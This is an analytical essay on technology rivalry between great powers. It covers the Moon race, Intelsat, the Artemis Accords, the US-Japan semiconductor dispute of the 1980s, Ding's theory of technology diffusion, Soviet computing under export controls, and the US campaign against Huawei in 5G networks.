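Some Asian regulators already accept Chinese certification. Wu reports that airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam fly nine of COMAC's smaller C909 jets, and that Air Cambodia agreed to buy 20 more in July 2026. The C919 made its first scheduled international flight, from Beijing to Mongolia, in August, according to Euronews' *Can China’s C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?* (2026), but Chinese airlines operate its foreign routes. Chinese resources were enough to build a working airliner and fill a home order book, but limited acceptance abroad and COMAC's low output have so far kept it from selling widely in other countries.

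### The Moon race and satellite networks

Apollo is the clearest example in this history of material superiority deciding a race. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961. President Kennedy then chose a Moon landing as the goal, partly because his advisers thought it would need a far bigger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead would count for less. The United States had spent about $26 billion on Apollo by 1973. At the peak, NASA received more than 4 percent of the federal budget, and around 400,000 people worked on the programme. The Soviet Union committed itself to a landing only in 1964, divided the work between rival design bureaus, and lost all four of the giant N1 rockets it launched.

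Apollo astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. Australia and Spain hosted important tracking stations, but otherwise the United States needed little help and nobody's approval. Because the goal was so clear, nobody could dispute who had won.

A satellite telephone network is useful only if other countries connect to it. In 1964 the United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat to run one. The American company Comsat managed Intelsat and held a 61 percent stake. European members resented this, and in 1971 the United States agreed to limit any member's voting share to 40 percent and to phase out Comsat's control. The same year, the Soviet Union and eight allies founded Intersputnik, which gave every member one vote.

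By the mid-1980s Intelsat had more than 100 members and Intersputnik had about 14. Intersputnik's equal votes evidently weren't enough to attract countries. Intelsat had better satellites and, more importantly, connected the places people wanted to call, so its success followed largely from resources. American concessions probably helped keep the Europeans in Intelsat, as Ikenberry's theory predicts, but they also had no comparable network to join.

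The United States was less accommodating about rockets. When France and West Germany asked it to launch their Symphonie communications satellites, it agreed only on condition that the satellites not compete commercially with Intelsat. This protected Intelsat for a few years, but it also strengthened the case for a European rocket, Ariane, which governments approved in 1973. By the 1990s Ariane was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites.

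### The Artemis Accords and the Chinese-Russian lunar station

Today the United States and China lead rival groups for exploring the Moon. The American-led group has the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles on matters such as sharing scientific data and using lunar resources. Eight countries signed the accords at their launch in October 2020, and Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026, according to *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026).

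China and Russia presented plans for the International Lunar Research Station in 2021. In April 2025, China's space agency counted 17 countries and international organisations as members (Liu, Yu and colleagues, *International Lunar Research Station attracts more partners*). China's stated goal was 50 countries. Many of the newer partners are universities, companies or astronomy associations, which SpaceNews took as a sign that the project was struggling to attract governments. Some countries hedge, including Thailand, which has joined both the station project and the US-led Artemis Accords.

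These totals don't measure the same thing. Signing the Accords doesn't commit a country to spend anything, and a country that wants to join the Artemis missions must negotiate a separate agreement with NASA, as the Secure World Foundation explains. Only a few signatories have contributed much. European countries built the module that supplied power and propulsion to Artemis II, which flew around the Moon in April 2026 with a Canadian among its four astronauts. Japan has agreed to provide a pressurised rover. On the other side, China supplies nearly all the rockets and landers. Russia hopes to launch a 5-kilowatt nuclear power plant in the 2030s, according to Moon Monday's *Achievements and shortfalls in global lunar exploration this half year*.

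Partners have limited influence over the leader's plans. In 2026 NASA cancelled Gateway, a space station it had planned to put in orbit around the Moon, even though Europe, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates had agreed to provide parts. Countries have kept signing the Artemis Accords since then, perhaps because signing requires little of them.

China aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. If it gets there before the Americans return, the United States' much larger group of partners, the signatories of the Artemis Accords, will have made little difference to who came first. Those partners could matter more later, when countries have to agree on who may mine where and how far apart their bases should be. Nobody is mining the Moon yet, so no signatory has had to choose between the accords' principles and its own interests there.

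## Computer chips and the Japanese challenge, 1976 to 1998

In the 1980s Japan overtook the United States in semiconductors, the chips inside computers and most other electronic goods, even though it relied on American troops for much of its defence and on American customers for much of its income. The United States regained the lead within a few years.

Japan's breakthrough came in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold data while a computer works on it. One firm's DRAMs could replace another's, so customers chose on price and reliability. A new generation with four times the capacity appeared every three or four years, which gave newcomers repeated chances to catch up. The peak market shares below come from Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, and the launch years come from Irwin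 (1996), *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*.

| DRAM generation | Launched | American firms | Japanese firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 1970 | 95% | 5% |
| 4K | 1973 | 83% | 17% |
| 16K | 1976 | 59% | 41% |
| 64K | 1979 | 29% | 71% |
| 256K | 1982 | 8% | 92% |
| 1M | 1985 | 4% | 96% |
| 4M | 1989 | 2% | 98% |

These shares leave out the chips that AT&T and IBM, then the world's largest chipmaker, made for their own use, so the American collapse was less complete than it looks. Across all semiconductors, American firms led Japanese ones by 59 to 28 percent in 1978. The two were level at about 45 percent by mid-1985. Japan then moved ahead, and in 1989 it led by 48 to 43 percent, even with the chips IBM made for itself included.

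### How Japanese firms took the lead

In 1976 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought five electronics companies together in the VLSI Project. VLSI stands for "very large scale integration", which means packing ever more transistors onto a chip. The project cost about $330 million over four years, and the government paid 40 percent. NTT, the state telephone company, ran a separate programme of about $180 million.

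The evidence that these projects explained Japan's success is fairly weak, though many Americans thought they did. The companies disliked MITI's plan for a joint laboratory and accepted it mainly to get the subsidies. They spent at least 80 percent of the VLSI Project's budget in their own laboratories. Much of the research went into drawing circuits with electron beams or X-rays, which had still not replaced light two decades later. Matsushita, which took no part, announced a chip beyond the project's original target while the project was still running. The American government also spent far more on semiconductor research than Japan's did, about ten times as much in 1986, though mostly for defence.

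The companies' own money probably mattered more. From 1978 to 1985 Japanese chipmakers invested about 28 percent of their sales in new plants and equipment, compared with 16 percent for American chipmakers. They belonged to large electronics groups with close ties to banks, so they could keep building during recessions. Most of their American competitors were smaller specialists that cut back in bad years and ran short of capacity when demand returned.

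Japanese chips were also better made. In 1981 a Hewlett-Packard representative told an industry conference that the company's Japanese memory chips had far fewer defects than its American ones. Japanese factories also threw away a smaller share of their chips. In 1986 about 75 percent of their chips worked, compared with 60 percent in American factories. If a wafer holds 100 chips and costs $450 to process, each working chip costs $6.00 at the Japanese rate and $7.50 at the American one.

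Japanese firms were also lucky. They had made chips for pocket calculators, which needed a low-power design called CMOS. By 1984 CMOS had become cheaper than the design most American firms used, and it soon became the standard for almost all chips.

### The 1986 agreement and the 1987 tariffs

Memory prices collapsed in the recession of 1985, and all but two of the American firms that sold DRAMs on the open market stopped making them. In June the Semiconductor Industry Association complained to the US government that Japan was shutting out American chips. Micron, a small DRAM maker in Idaho, accused Japanese firms of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the home price. In December the Commerce Department opened its own dumping case without a company's request.

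The dumping charge was debatable. A chipmaker's costs fall quickly as it gains experience, so a price below its current cost can make sense if it brings in enough orders. Texas Instruments had priced chips this way in the 1960s. But the charge was very useful in negotiations. The Commerce Department set provisional duties of up to 109 percent on newer DRAMs, with final rulings due around the end of July 1986. The House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if talks failed.

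Japan settled shortly before midnight on 30 July. Under the Semiconductor Agreement, the Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese firm's memory chips in the United States, and Japan agreed to monitor prices in other countries. A confidential letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), said that Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. Foreign firms then held 8.5 percent. Washington treated the 20 percent figure as a commitment, but Tokyo denied having guaranteed anything.

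By early 1987 the foreign share had barely changed, and Japanese chips were still cheap in other Asian markets. According to Irwin, the CIA lured salesmen from the Japanese firm Oki into selling DRAMs below the minimum price in Hong Kong, and American officials showed the invoices to Japan's negotiators. In April President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, the first such action against Japan since the Second World War.

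The tariffs covered less than half a percent of Japan's exports to the United States, so their direct cost was tiny. But because of them, Japanese firms began following MITI's instructions to cut output, which many had been evading. Washington lifted the tariffs related to dumping within the year and kept the rest until 1991, when a new agreement dropped the minimum prices and put the 20 percent figure in the public text. Foreign firms' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992.

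### Pressure on an ally

Nearly two-fifths of Japan's exports went to the United States in 1986, and roughly 50,000 American troops were based in Japan. The Japanese government had no comparable threat to make. A trade war would have hurt exports to its largest market and strained its only military alliance.

The threats on record were all about trade, however, and the alliance also held Washington back. The State Department and the National Security Council were reluctant to call an ally an unfair trader. In January 1985 the secretaries of state and defence talked Reagan out of demanding import targets from Japan. The chip industry made progress only after its executives won over Secretary of State George Shultz. Japan's dependence on American military protection probably made it less willing to retaliate, but access to the American market is the better-documented source of leverage.

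In 1986, MITI could deliver most of what the United States wanted by pressing a few large companies. The United States had less success with Turkey in 2003, when it asked for something that parliament had to approve and most voters opposed. Japan complied but did not accept that the demand was fair, much as Hurd would expect of a rule that rests on coercion. When the Americans complained about a dip in the foreign market share in 1993, a MITI official said Japan would never negotiate such an arrangement again. The market-share target lapsed in 1996.

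### Why American chipmakers recovered

American firms regained a slight lead in world chip sales in the early 1990s. The trade agreement helped them most inside Japan. Irwin attributes the rise in foreign sales there mainly to MITI's pressure on buyers and to a greater effort by American firms, and reports little evidence that better American products caused it. Japan bought about a third of the world's chips at the time, so the rise in the foreign share of its market from 8.5 to 20.2 percent equaled at most about 4 percent of the world market. That gain was useful because the American and Japanese shares of world sales were only five points apart in 1989, though some of the gain went to Korean and European firms.

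The minimum prices are harder to defend. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that they hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. Japanese firms made about 90 percent of the memory chips, so they collected most of the extra profit, which was $3 billion to $4 billion by one estimate. The minimum prices also didn't apply within Japan, so American computer makers paid more for memory than their Japanese competitors.

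Industry officials reply that higher prices for another kind of memory chip gave Intel the money to develop its microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. Nobody can check what Intel would have done without the agreement. The Los Angeles Times (1995) quoted an American equipment maker who thought the US government's firmness had discouraged dumping and the misuse of intellectual property.

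SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American companies founded in 1987, has a weaker claim to credit for the recovery. The companies together paid about $100 million a year, and the Defense Department paid about the same. The members were reluctant to share secrets and couldn't agree on a research programme, so SEMATECH turned to helping the suppliers of chipmaking machines. Its spending on such projects rose from $30 million in 1989 to $130 million in 1991. Members were generally pleased with it, and one study found that it saved them about $300 million a year in duplicated research. But Langlois and Steinmueller point out that the recovery had begun before SEMATECH produced many results. American factories did improve, and by 1991 about 84 percent of their chips worked, compared with 93 percent in Japan.

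South Korean competition explains Japan's losses better than America's gains. Korean companies spent nearly $1.2 billion to enter the business in 1984 and 1985, and recruited Korean engineers who had trained in the United States. The companies entered during a slump, but the high prices that followed the 1986 agreement helped them expand. By 1993 Samsung was the world's largest maker of memory chips. In 1996 the three Korean firms among the top ten sold $8.4 billion of DRAMs, compared with $11 billion for the five Japanese firms. By 1998 Korea had passed Japan.

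The shift to microprocessors has the strongest evidence behind it. Sales of microprocessors and related chips grew from about $7 billion in 1988 to $24 billion in 1994, and American firms made roughly two-thirds of them. Intel sold nearly $10 billion of chips in 1994, more than any other company. These chips depended more on clever design than on perfect manufacturing, and the American personal computer industry bought huge numbers of them. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan also lists the shift from memory to microprocessors among the causes of Japan's decline.

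The memory market grew quickly too, from about $12 billion to $32 billion over the same six years. If Japanese firms had kept nearly all of it, they might have stayed level with the Americans. Microprocessors and Korean competition therefore explain more together than either does alone. The yen also roughly doubled against the dollar between 1985 and the early 1990s, which made Japanese chips more expensive abroad.

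American firms abandoned DRAMs because they were losing to Japanese firms, which stayed in the market as prices fell. Losing the DRAM market freed Intel to concentrate on a more profitable product, an advantage few people would have predicted in 1985.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses Japan's experience to support a broader theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity and computers, matter more to a country's rise than dominance in one new industry, because they can improve almost every industry. Many other scholars think a country rises by dominating the most important new industry of its time, which they call the *leading sector*. As Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, the country that spreads a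 general-purpose technology most widely gains the most, wherever it was invented.

If chipmaking is 2 percent of a country's economy and doubles in size, national output rises by 2 percent. If another country uses computers to raise productivity by 5 percent in industries that make up 60 percent of its economy, its output rises by 3 percent, even if it imports every chip.

Ding applies the theory to three industrial revolutions. He named the leading sectors in an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank.

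| Period | Leading sector and country | General technology | Country that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution | Cotton textiles, Britain | Iron machinery and mechanisation | Britain |
| Second industrial revolution | Chemicals, Germany | Machine tools and standardised manufacturing | United States |
| Third industrial revolution | Consumer electronics, Japan | Computers | United States |

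The mechanism is broad engineering education. A few brilliant inventors can start a new industry, but thousands of ordinary firms need competent engineers who can adapt the technology to their own work. British associations trained mechanics and connected them with scientists and businessmen. In the late twentieth century, American universities trained large numbers of software engineers, and Ding argues that Japan's education system was slower to do so.

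Langlois and Steinmueller provide some independent support. Japan's large computer makers sold incompatible systems, while American firms settled on common standards for personal computers. Between 1989 and 1994, while Japan was making many of the world's best chips, its share of world demand for chips used in computers fell from 41 to 20 percent, although a change in definitions exaggerates the drop.

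The British case is less helpful to Ding because Britain led in both cotton and mechanisation, so both theories predict the same winner. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he says that the slow spread of iron machinery was the real driver, but the two theories predict different winners only in the German and Japanese cases.

Japan may also have fallen behind for other reasons. Its property and stock markets crashed in the early 1990s, and its banks spent years dealing with bad loans. With about half the population of the United States, it would have needed twice the income per person to match the American economy in size. The political scientist David Kang argues in a 2025 review roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues), that Japan was never likely to catch up but that China is.

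Daniel Drezner objects in the same roundtable that the theory works mainly in hindsight. Governments can't use it to recognise the next general-purpose technology, and the benefits can take decades to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that computers still hadn't shown up in the productivity statistics. Few politicians will plan that far ahead. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding should specify in advance which institutions spread a technology well, since otherwise it's easy to credit a country's success to whatever schools it had. They also think he pays too little attention to politicians who block a technology and to countries' dependence on foreign suppliers.

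Ding expects China to have trouble turning its AI research into wider economic strength. In an earlier article he found that China ranked about 14th on average for measures of innovation but only about 47th for measures of diffusion, such as businesses' use of computers. He also counted 159 American universities, but only 29 Chinese ones, with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. This count is a rough measure of how many places can train competent AI engineers, and it leaves out people who learn at work or from AI systems. The figures also predate the spread of cheap Chinese open-weight models.

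### The Soviet Union outside the trading bloc

The Soviet Union trained several times as many engineers a year as the United States but fell far behind in computing. This suggests that having many engineers is not enough to spread a technology.

By the late 1960s Soviet engineers had built the BESM-6, a fast computer of their own design. At the end of the decade the government chose instead to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, partly to use the large stock of software already written for it. The first Soviet-bloc copies appeared in 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet factories later copied Intel's microprocessors and the Apple II. Copying saved design work, but engineers couldn't start until the original was available, and they couldn't learn from a blueprint how to manufacture the chips reliably.

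Western *export controls*, legal limits on selling listed goods to certain countries, made this harder. From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated them through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the rules under its own laws, so the United States could not cut off access to Western technology by itself.

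Soviet agents bought or stole thousands of machines and documents despite the export controls. Between 1982 and 1984, a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sale became public in 1987, during the chip dispute. American politicians smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and Japan tightened its export laws.

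CoCom probably delayed Soviet computing, but the Soviet system caused much of the delay. Central planners rewarded factories for meeting output targets, so managers had little reason to stop production and install unfamiliar equipment. The state also restricted access to photocopiers because it feared uncensored publishing, and the same fear made it unlikely to welcome home computers and printers. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union had a few hundred thousand personal computers, while the United States had tens of millions.

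Taiwan had a tiny fraction of the Soviet Union's population and military power, but it did much better at making chips from inside the Western trading system. In the mid-1970s a Taiwanese research institute licensed CMOS technology from the American company RCA. Engineers moved back and forth between Taiwan and the United States, and by 1996 Taiwanese factories made about 40 percent of the output of American chip designers that had no factories. Taiwan's market economy also helped, so Western access alone doesn't explain its success. But Taiwanese engineers could buy current machines, ask the suppliers how to use them and sell their chips to American customers, while Soviet engineers often had to work from stolen examples.

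## 5G networks and Huawei, 2012 to 2026

In the 1980s the United States could press Japan over memory chips because Japanese firms needed American customers. It had much less leverage three decades later, when it tried to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of the world's mobile networks. Huawei sold very little in the United States, and no large American company made competing equipment, as Michael Laha noted on the website ChinaFile in 2019. Washington therefore had to persuade other governments to turn down the market leader and buy from Ericsson of Sweden or Nokia of Finland.

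### Where an advantage in 5G could lie

5G is the fifth generation of mobile phone technology, which operators began to sell widely in 2019. In a 5G network, the antennas and base stations of the radio access network (RAN) exchange signals with phones, while the core verifies users' identities and directs calls and data.

*The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) reports broad agreement that whoever controls 5G will have "an enormous strategic advantage". *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe revisited* (Rühlig, 2025) finds that the technology has so far disappointed. 5G's promoters promised millisecond response times for remote surgery and driverless cars, and connections for huge numbers of sensors, but European networks mostly deliver faster internet access. The more ambitious uses need a new core network, which few European operators have thought worth buying. South Korea,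 China and India have invested more, so the larger benefits may still come, but later.

Huawei's clearest advantage was money. In 2019 it spent about $19 billion on research across all its businesses, roughly twice as much as Ericsson and Nokia combined. Rühlig cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that Huawei had received up to $75 billion in state loans, tax breaks and other help over 25 years. Chinese state banks reportedly lent another $30 billion to its customers, and in poor countries such loans could matter more than the equipment. Operators generally found the equipment good as well as cheap.

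A manufacturer can also gain by getting its inventions into the technical standard. Every competitor then has to use them and usually has to pay for the patents, even in countries where the manufacturer sells no equipment.

### How companies chose the 5G codes

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), in which several hundred companies take part, writes the standards for mobile networks. It tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast, and each member company has one vote whatever its size. Among 100 voters, a bloc of 30 could therefore stop any proposal but would need 41 more votes to pass its own. Companies sign joint proposals to show how much support they have, so everyone can estimate how a vote would go.

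The best-known fight was over error-correcting codes. Radio noise corrupts some bits in a message, so the sender adds extra bits that let the receiver correct the errors. The crudest method is to send each bit three times. A receiver that gets 101 corrects this to 111, but the message is three times as long. Better codes need far fewer extra bits. 4G used turbo codes for data. The main candidates to replace them in 5G were low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Robert Gallager invented at MIT around 1960, and polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan published in 2009. Huawei had invested heavily in polar codes.

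3GPP members planned to choose the channel code for ordinary data at a meeting in Lisbon in October 2016, according to 3GPP's *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016). About 30 organisations backed LDPC, including Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia, Intel and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. In 3GPP's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC, Sony and others warned of "significant risk" in polar codes, which nobody had yet used commercially. They also had doubts about LDPC. At the meeting, members chose LDPC for large blocks of data and left the choice for smaller blocks open.

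In Reno a month later, ZTE, China's state operators and phone makers such as Xiaomi and OPPO backed Huawei, according to a Chinese blog post, *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*. The companies agreed to use LDPC for all ordinary data and polar codes for control messages, which tell a phone when and how to receive data. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016) called this "an agreement of sorts". Each camp was probably big enough to block the other, which would explain the split.

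The split also made engineering sense. Polar codes performed less well than LDPC on large blocks, but in simulations of short control messages they matched the reliability of the older 4G code with about 1.5 decibels less power, a saving of roughly 30 percent. National loyalty was also weaker than it later seemed. The Chinese company Lenovo had supported LDPC, and when Chinese internet users attacked it for this in 2018, its founder had to defend the company's patriotism.

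The patent income at stake was fairly modest. ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* found that no company dominated LDPC patents and that Huawei held about 23 percent of the granted polar patents. Huawei later capped royalties for all its 5G patents at $2.50 per phone, compared with up to $13 for Qualcomm's. But influence over standards lasts longer than a sale and is hard to take away. American phones use polar codes even though American networks exclude Huawei, and 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026), from a discussion moderated by ZTE, takes LDPC and polar codes as its starting point.

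### The American campaign

In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee called Huawei a threat to national security and advised American companies not to deal with it. The case against Huawei has changed little since then. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies and citizens to assist intelligence work, and Chinese courts are not independent enough to protect a company that refuses. Networks also need constant maintenance and software updates from their supplier, so Beijing could order Huawei to spy on a country, or could threaten to disable that country's network in a crisis.

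Huawei replies that its employees own it. Rühlig finds this unconvincing, because ownership doesn't give the employees control and the process for nominating their representatives is opaque. Those who doubted the case against Huawei asked for proof, and the head of France's cybersecurity agency said in January 2020 that there was no "smoking gun" in Europe. But the critics mainly worried about what Huawei might do under orders in future, which a clean record can't rule out.

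Australia acted first, in August 2018, when its government ruled out suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", as ECIPE's *5G and National Security* recounts. Australian officials thought 5G would spread sensitive functions from the network's core to its base stations, so keeping Huawei out of the core would no longer be enough. British officials disagreed, and much of the later dispute between allies was about this technical question.

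The Trump administration then combined threats with attempts to build a coalition. In May 2019 it restricted American sales to Huawei, and officials warned allies that they could lose access to American intelligence if they used Huawei. That month, representatives of more than 30 countries met in Prague and drew up the non-binding Prague Proposals, which advised governments to consider a supplier's home country and its laws. In January 2020 the European Union published its 5G toolbox, a set of measures, also non-binding, for limiting high-risk suppliers. By the end of 2020, the State Department said more than 50 countries had joined its Clean Network, a similarly non-binding programme for countries and operators that promised to avoid untrusted suppliers.

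CSIS's *Partners Favor Banning Huawei from Home Market* found strong support for a ban among European opinion leaders. This is some evidence that many people abroad saw the American argument as legitimate, though governments also had to weigh other things, including the cost of a ban.

### Britain's two decisions in 2020

Britain knew Huawei better than any other American ally. BT, its largest telecoms company, had used Huawei equipment since 2005. From 2010, Huawei funded a centre in Banbury that inspected its products under the supervision of British intelligence. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious flaws in Huawei's software and could give only limited assurance about the risks. British experts blamed the flaws on poor engineering, not on the Chinese state.

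On 28 January 2020 Boris Johnson's government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35 percent of the base stations in a 5G network but no part of the core. The United States had lobbied hard against this for more than a year. On 14 July the government reversed its decision and told operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment at the end of the year and to remove all of it by the end of 2027. The culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, estimated that the restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

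The most important change in between was a US Commerce Department rule of 15 May, which barred foreign factories from using American tools or software to make Huawei-designed chips without a licence. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's most advanced chips, relied on American tools and stopped taking Huawei's orders. American suppliers dominated this part of the supply chain, so Washington could cut Huawei off from chips made in Taiwan.

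Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, and that inspectors could no longer be confident of managing the risk. The security evidence did change, but because of the American rule, not the discovery of a Chinese back door. The seven-year deadline fits this account, since a government that feared immediate sabotage would be unlikely to leave the equipment in place that long.

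The chip rule may also have given ministers a respectable reason to do what they already needed to do. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had voted for a complete ban, cutting the government's majority from about 80 to 24. Anger at China grew with the pandemic and the security law Beijing imposed on Hong Kong on 30 June. On the day of the reversal, Trump said he had talked many countries out of using Huawei "myself, for the most part". Matt Hancock, the health secretary, replied that all sorts of people might try to claim credit.

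Neither alliance pressure nor the chip rule fully explains the reversal. Alliance pressure alone had failed in January. The chip rule applied equally to countries that kept Huawei, and Australia had banned the company two years earlier without any cut in Huawei's chip supply. The rule probably determined the timing and the official reason, while the revolt in parliament, which American warnings had encouraged, made it difficult for the government to defend its first decision.

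### Germany and the countries that kept Huawei

Germany faced the same chip rule as Britain and hosted far more American troops, but it took four more years to reach a much weaker decision. Under a July 2024 agreement, operators are to remove Chinese components from the core by the end of 2026 and replace the Chinese software that manages the radio network by the end of 2029, but they can keep the antennas. Rühlig calls the deal largely symbolic and expects the Chinese share of Germany's radio network to stay around 60 percent until at least 2028. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in November 2025 that Germany would keep Huawei out of 6G.

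The United States and China had both threatened Berlin. The American ambassador warned that Washington might share less intelligence, but it never did. China's ambassador said in 2019 that excluding Huawei would have "consequences", which worried German carmakers because China was their largest market. Such consequences could include lost business. After Sweden banned Huawei in October 2020, Ericsson's share of a big Chinese 5G contract fell to about 2 percent, from 11 percent the year before. Ericsson's chief executive had opposed the ban.

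Resistance to the American campaign was more common outside Europe. KUNM's *China's Tech Giant Huawei Spans Much Of The Globe* (2019) reported that much of Africa, the Middle East and the Americas planned to keep using Huawei. Many operators there already had its 4G equipment, and adding 5G from the same supplier is cheaper than switching. Huawei had built most of Brazil's 4G, and Brazil let operators use it for 5G too. Malaysia hedged by having Ericsson build its first 5G network and letting the operator of the second choose Huawei and ZTE.

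Even a large American offer could fail, as one did in the United Arab Emirates. Washington would deliver 50 F-35 fighters, part of a $23 billion arms package, only if the country dropped Huawei and met other conditions. The Emirates suspended the talks in December 2021.

### What predicts a ban

Christie and colleagues compared policies on Huawei in 70 large and medium-sized economies. As of October 2021, six countries had banned Huawei from 5G entirely, 23 restricted it or had operators that avoided it, 23 were open to it, and 18 used it freely. They then estimated how likely a country was to fall into each group, given its ties with the United States.

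| Ties with the United States | Chance of using Huawei freely | Chance of a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No alliance or partnership | 41% | 2% |
| Alliance or partnership | 20% | 6% |
| Fewest American troops | 44% | 2% |
| Most American troops | 5% | 25% |
| No arms from the United States | 31% | 4% |
| Largest share of arms from the United States | 8% | 18% |

Dependence on American protection predicted a country's policy on Huawei better than a formal alliance did. Trade mattered little. Countries that bought a larger share of their imports from China were somewhat more accepting of Huawei, but exports to China and trade with the United States made no clear difference. *Technology War Frontier* (Li 2024), a master's thesis, also found that arms transfers were an important influence.

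Christie and colleagues counted countries that signed a 5G security agreement with the United States as restricting Huawei. This weakens their results, because the outcome measure itself partly reflects close ties to Washington. They also tested security ties, trade and national power in separate models, because 70 countries are too few to test many variables at once. Countries with many American troops are often also rich, and the models can't fully separate the two effects.

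Many countries' policies on Huawei did not match their security ties to the United States. The Philippines and Thailand are American treaty allies, and Kuwait and Qatar host thousands of American troops, but all four used Huawei freely. Sweden banned it more than three years before joining NATO. India and Vietnam are not American allies, but both have territorial disputes with China and both restricted or avoided Huawei, as Walt's theory of balancing against threats would predict. The study found no effect of distance from Beijing, but it could not measure how threatening China's intentions seemed.

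All six countries with full bans on Christie and colleagues' list were democracies (Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland, Romania and Sweden), while only a minority of the 18 that used Huawei freely were. This suggests a link between democracy and bans, which they didn't test. Rich democracies are also the countries most likely to have American protection and the money to pay more for equipment, so the list can't show that democracy itself made the difference.

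### Europe's attempt at binding rules

Five years after the voluntary toolbox was adopted, 17 of the 27 EU members had not fully applied it, according to figures from the consultancy Strand Consult in European Business Review. Chinese suppliers provided all the equipment in Cyprus's networks and about two-thirds of Austria's.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to make the rules binding. Its draft would let the EU name countries that pose a cybersecurity risk and then list high-risk suppliers with ties to them. Mobile operators would have 36 months from the list's publication to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). In an April statement, the Chinese commerce ministry (MOFCOM) objected to the criteria as "highly subjective and arbitrary".

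The heads of 17 European operators warned in September that the rules could cost the industry up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). That is about €90 for every EU resident, more than twice Britain's estimate per person. It also exceeds worldwide sales of radio network equipment in 2025, which were about $35 billion, so the estimate presumably covers much more than radios. The operators have a strong incentive to estimate high because they would have to pay. Still, replacing equipment can cost more than planned. In the United States, small operators asked for about $5 billion to remove Chinese equipment, and Congress at first provided less than $2 billion.

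EU governments have since weakened the draft. In September they proposed a more flexible deadline (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). In late November they reportedly dropped the power to name risky countries because they feared Chinese retaliation. The EU could still exclude individual companies such as Huawei (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name adversaries would reduce Europe's influence.

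### What Huawei lost and kept

Huawei's largest losses were in phones. It was briefly the world's biggest smartphone maker in 2020, but without advanced chips and Google's apps, its phone sales abroad collapsed. Huawei's total revenue fell by almost 30 percent in 2021, though by 2024 it had recovered most of the lost revenue. According to ITIF (2025), an American think tank, Huawei now has its own operating system with nearly a billion users and says it had replaced more than 13,000 foreign components by 2023. ITIF estimates that American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei from 2021 to 2024.

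Huawei was still the largest supplier of radio network equipment in 2025, although outside China it came second to Ericsson. The table shows the research firm Omdia's ranking by revenue, which TelecomTV reported in *RAN market stabilises at $35bn*.

| Region | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Ericsson | Nokia | Samsung |
| Europe | Ericsson | Nokia | Huawei |
| Asia and Oceania | Huawei | ZTE | Ericsson |
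| Middle East and Africa | Huawei | Nokia | Ericsson |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Huawei | Ericsson | Nokia |

Huawei's share of the global telecoms equipment market was about 28 percent in 2019 and 31 percent in 2024. Much of that share comes from China's huge market, where Ericsson and Nokia now sell little. But Huawei also gained ground abroad in the first half of 2026, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points outside China, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates*. Some of the shift came from fast-growing products other than mobile radios. The bans shut Huawei out of several rich markets and protected its competitors there, but did not stop its growth elsewhere.

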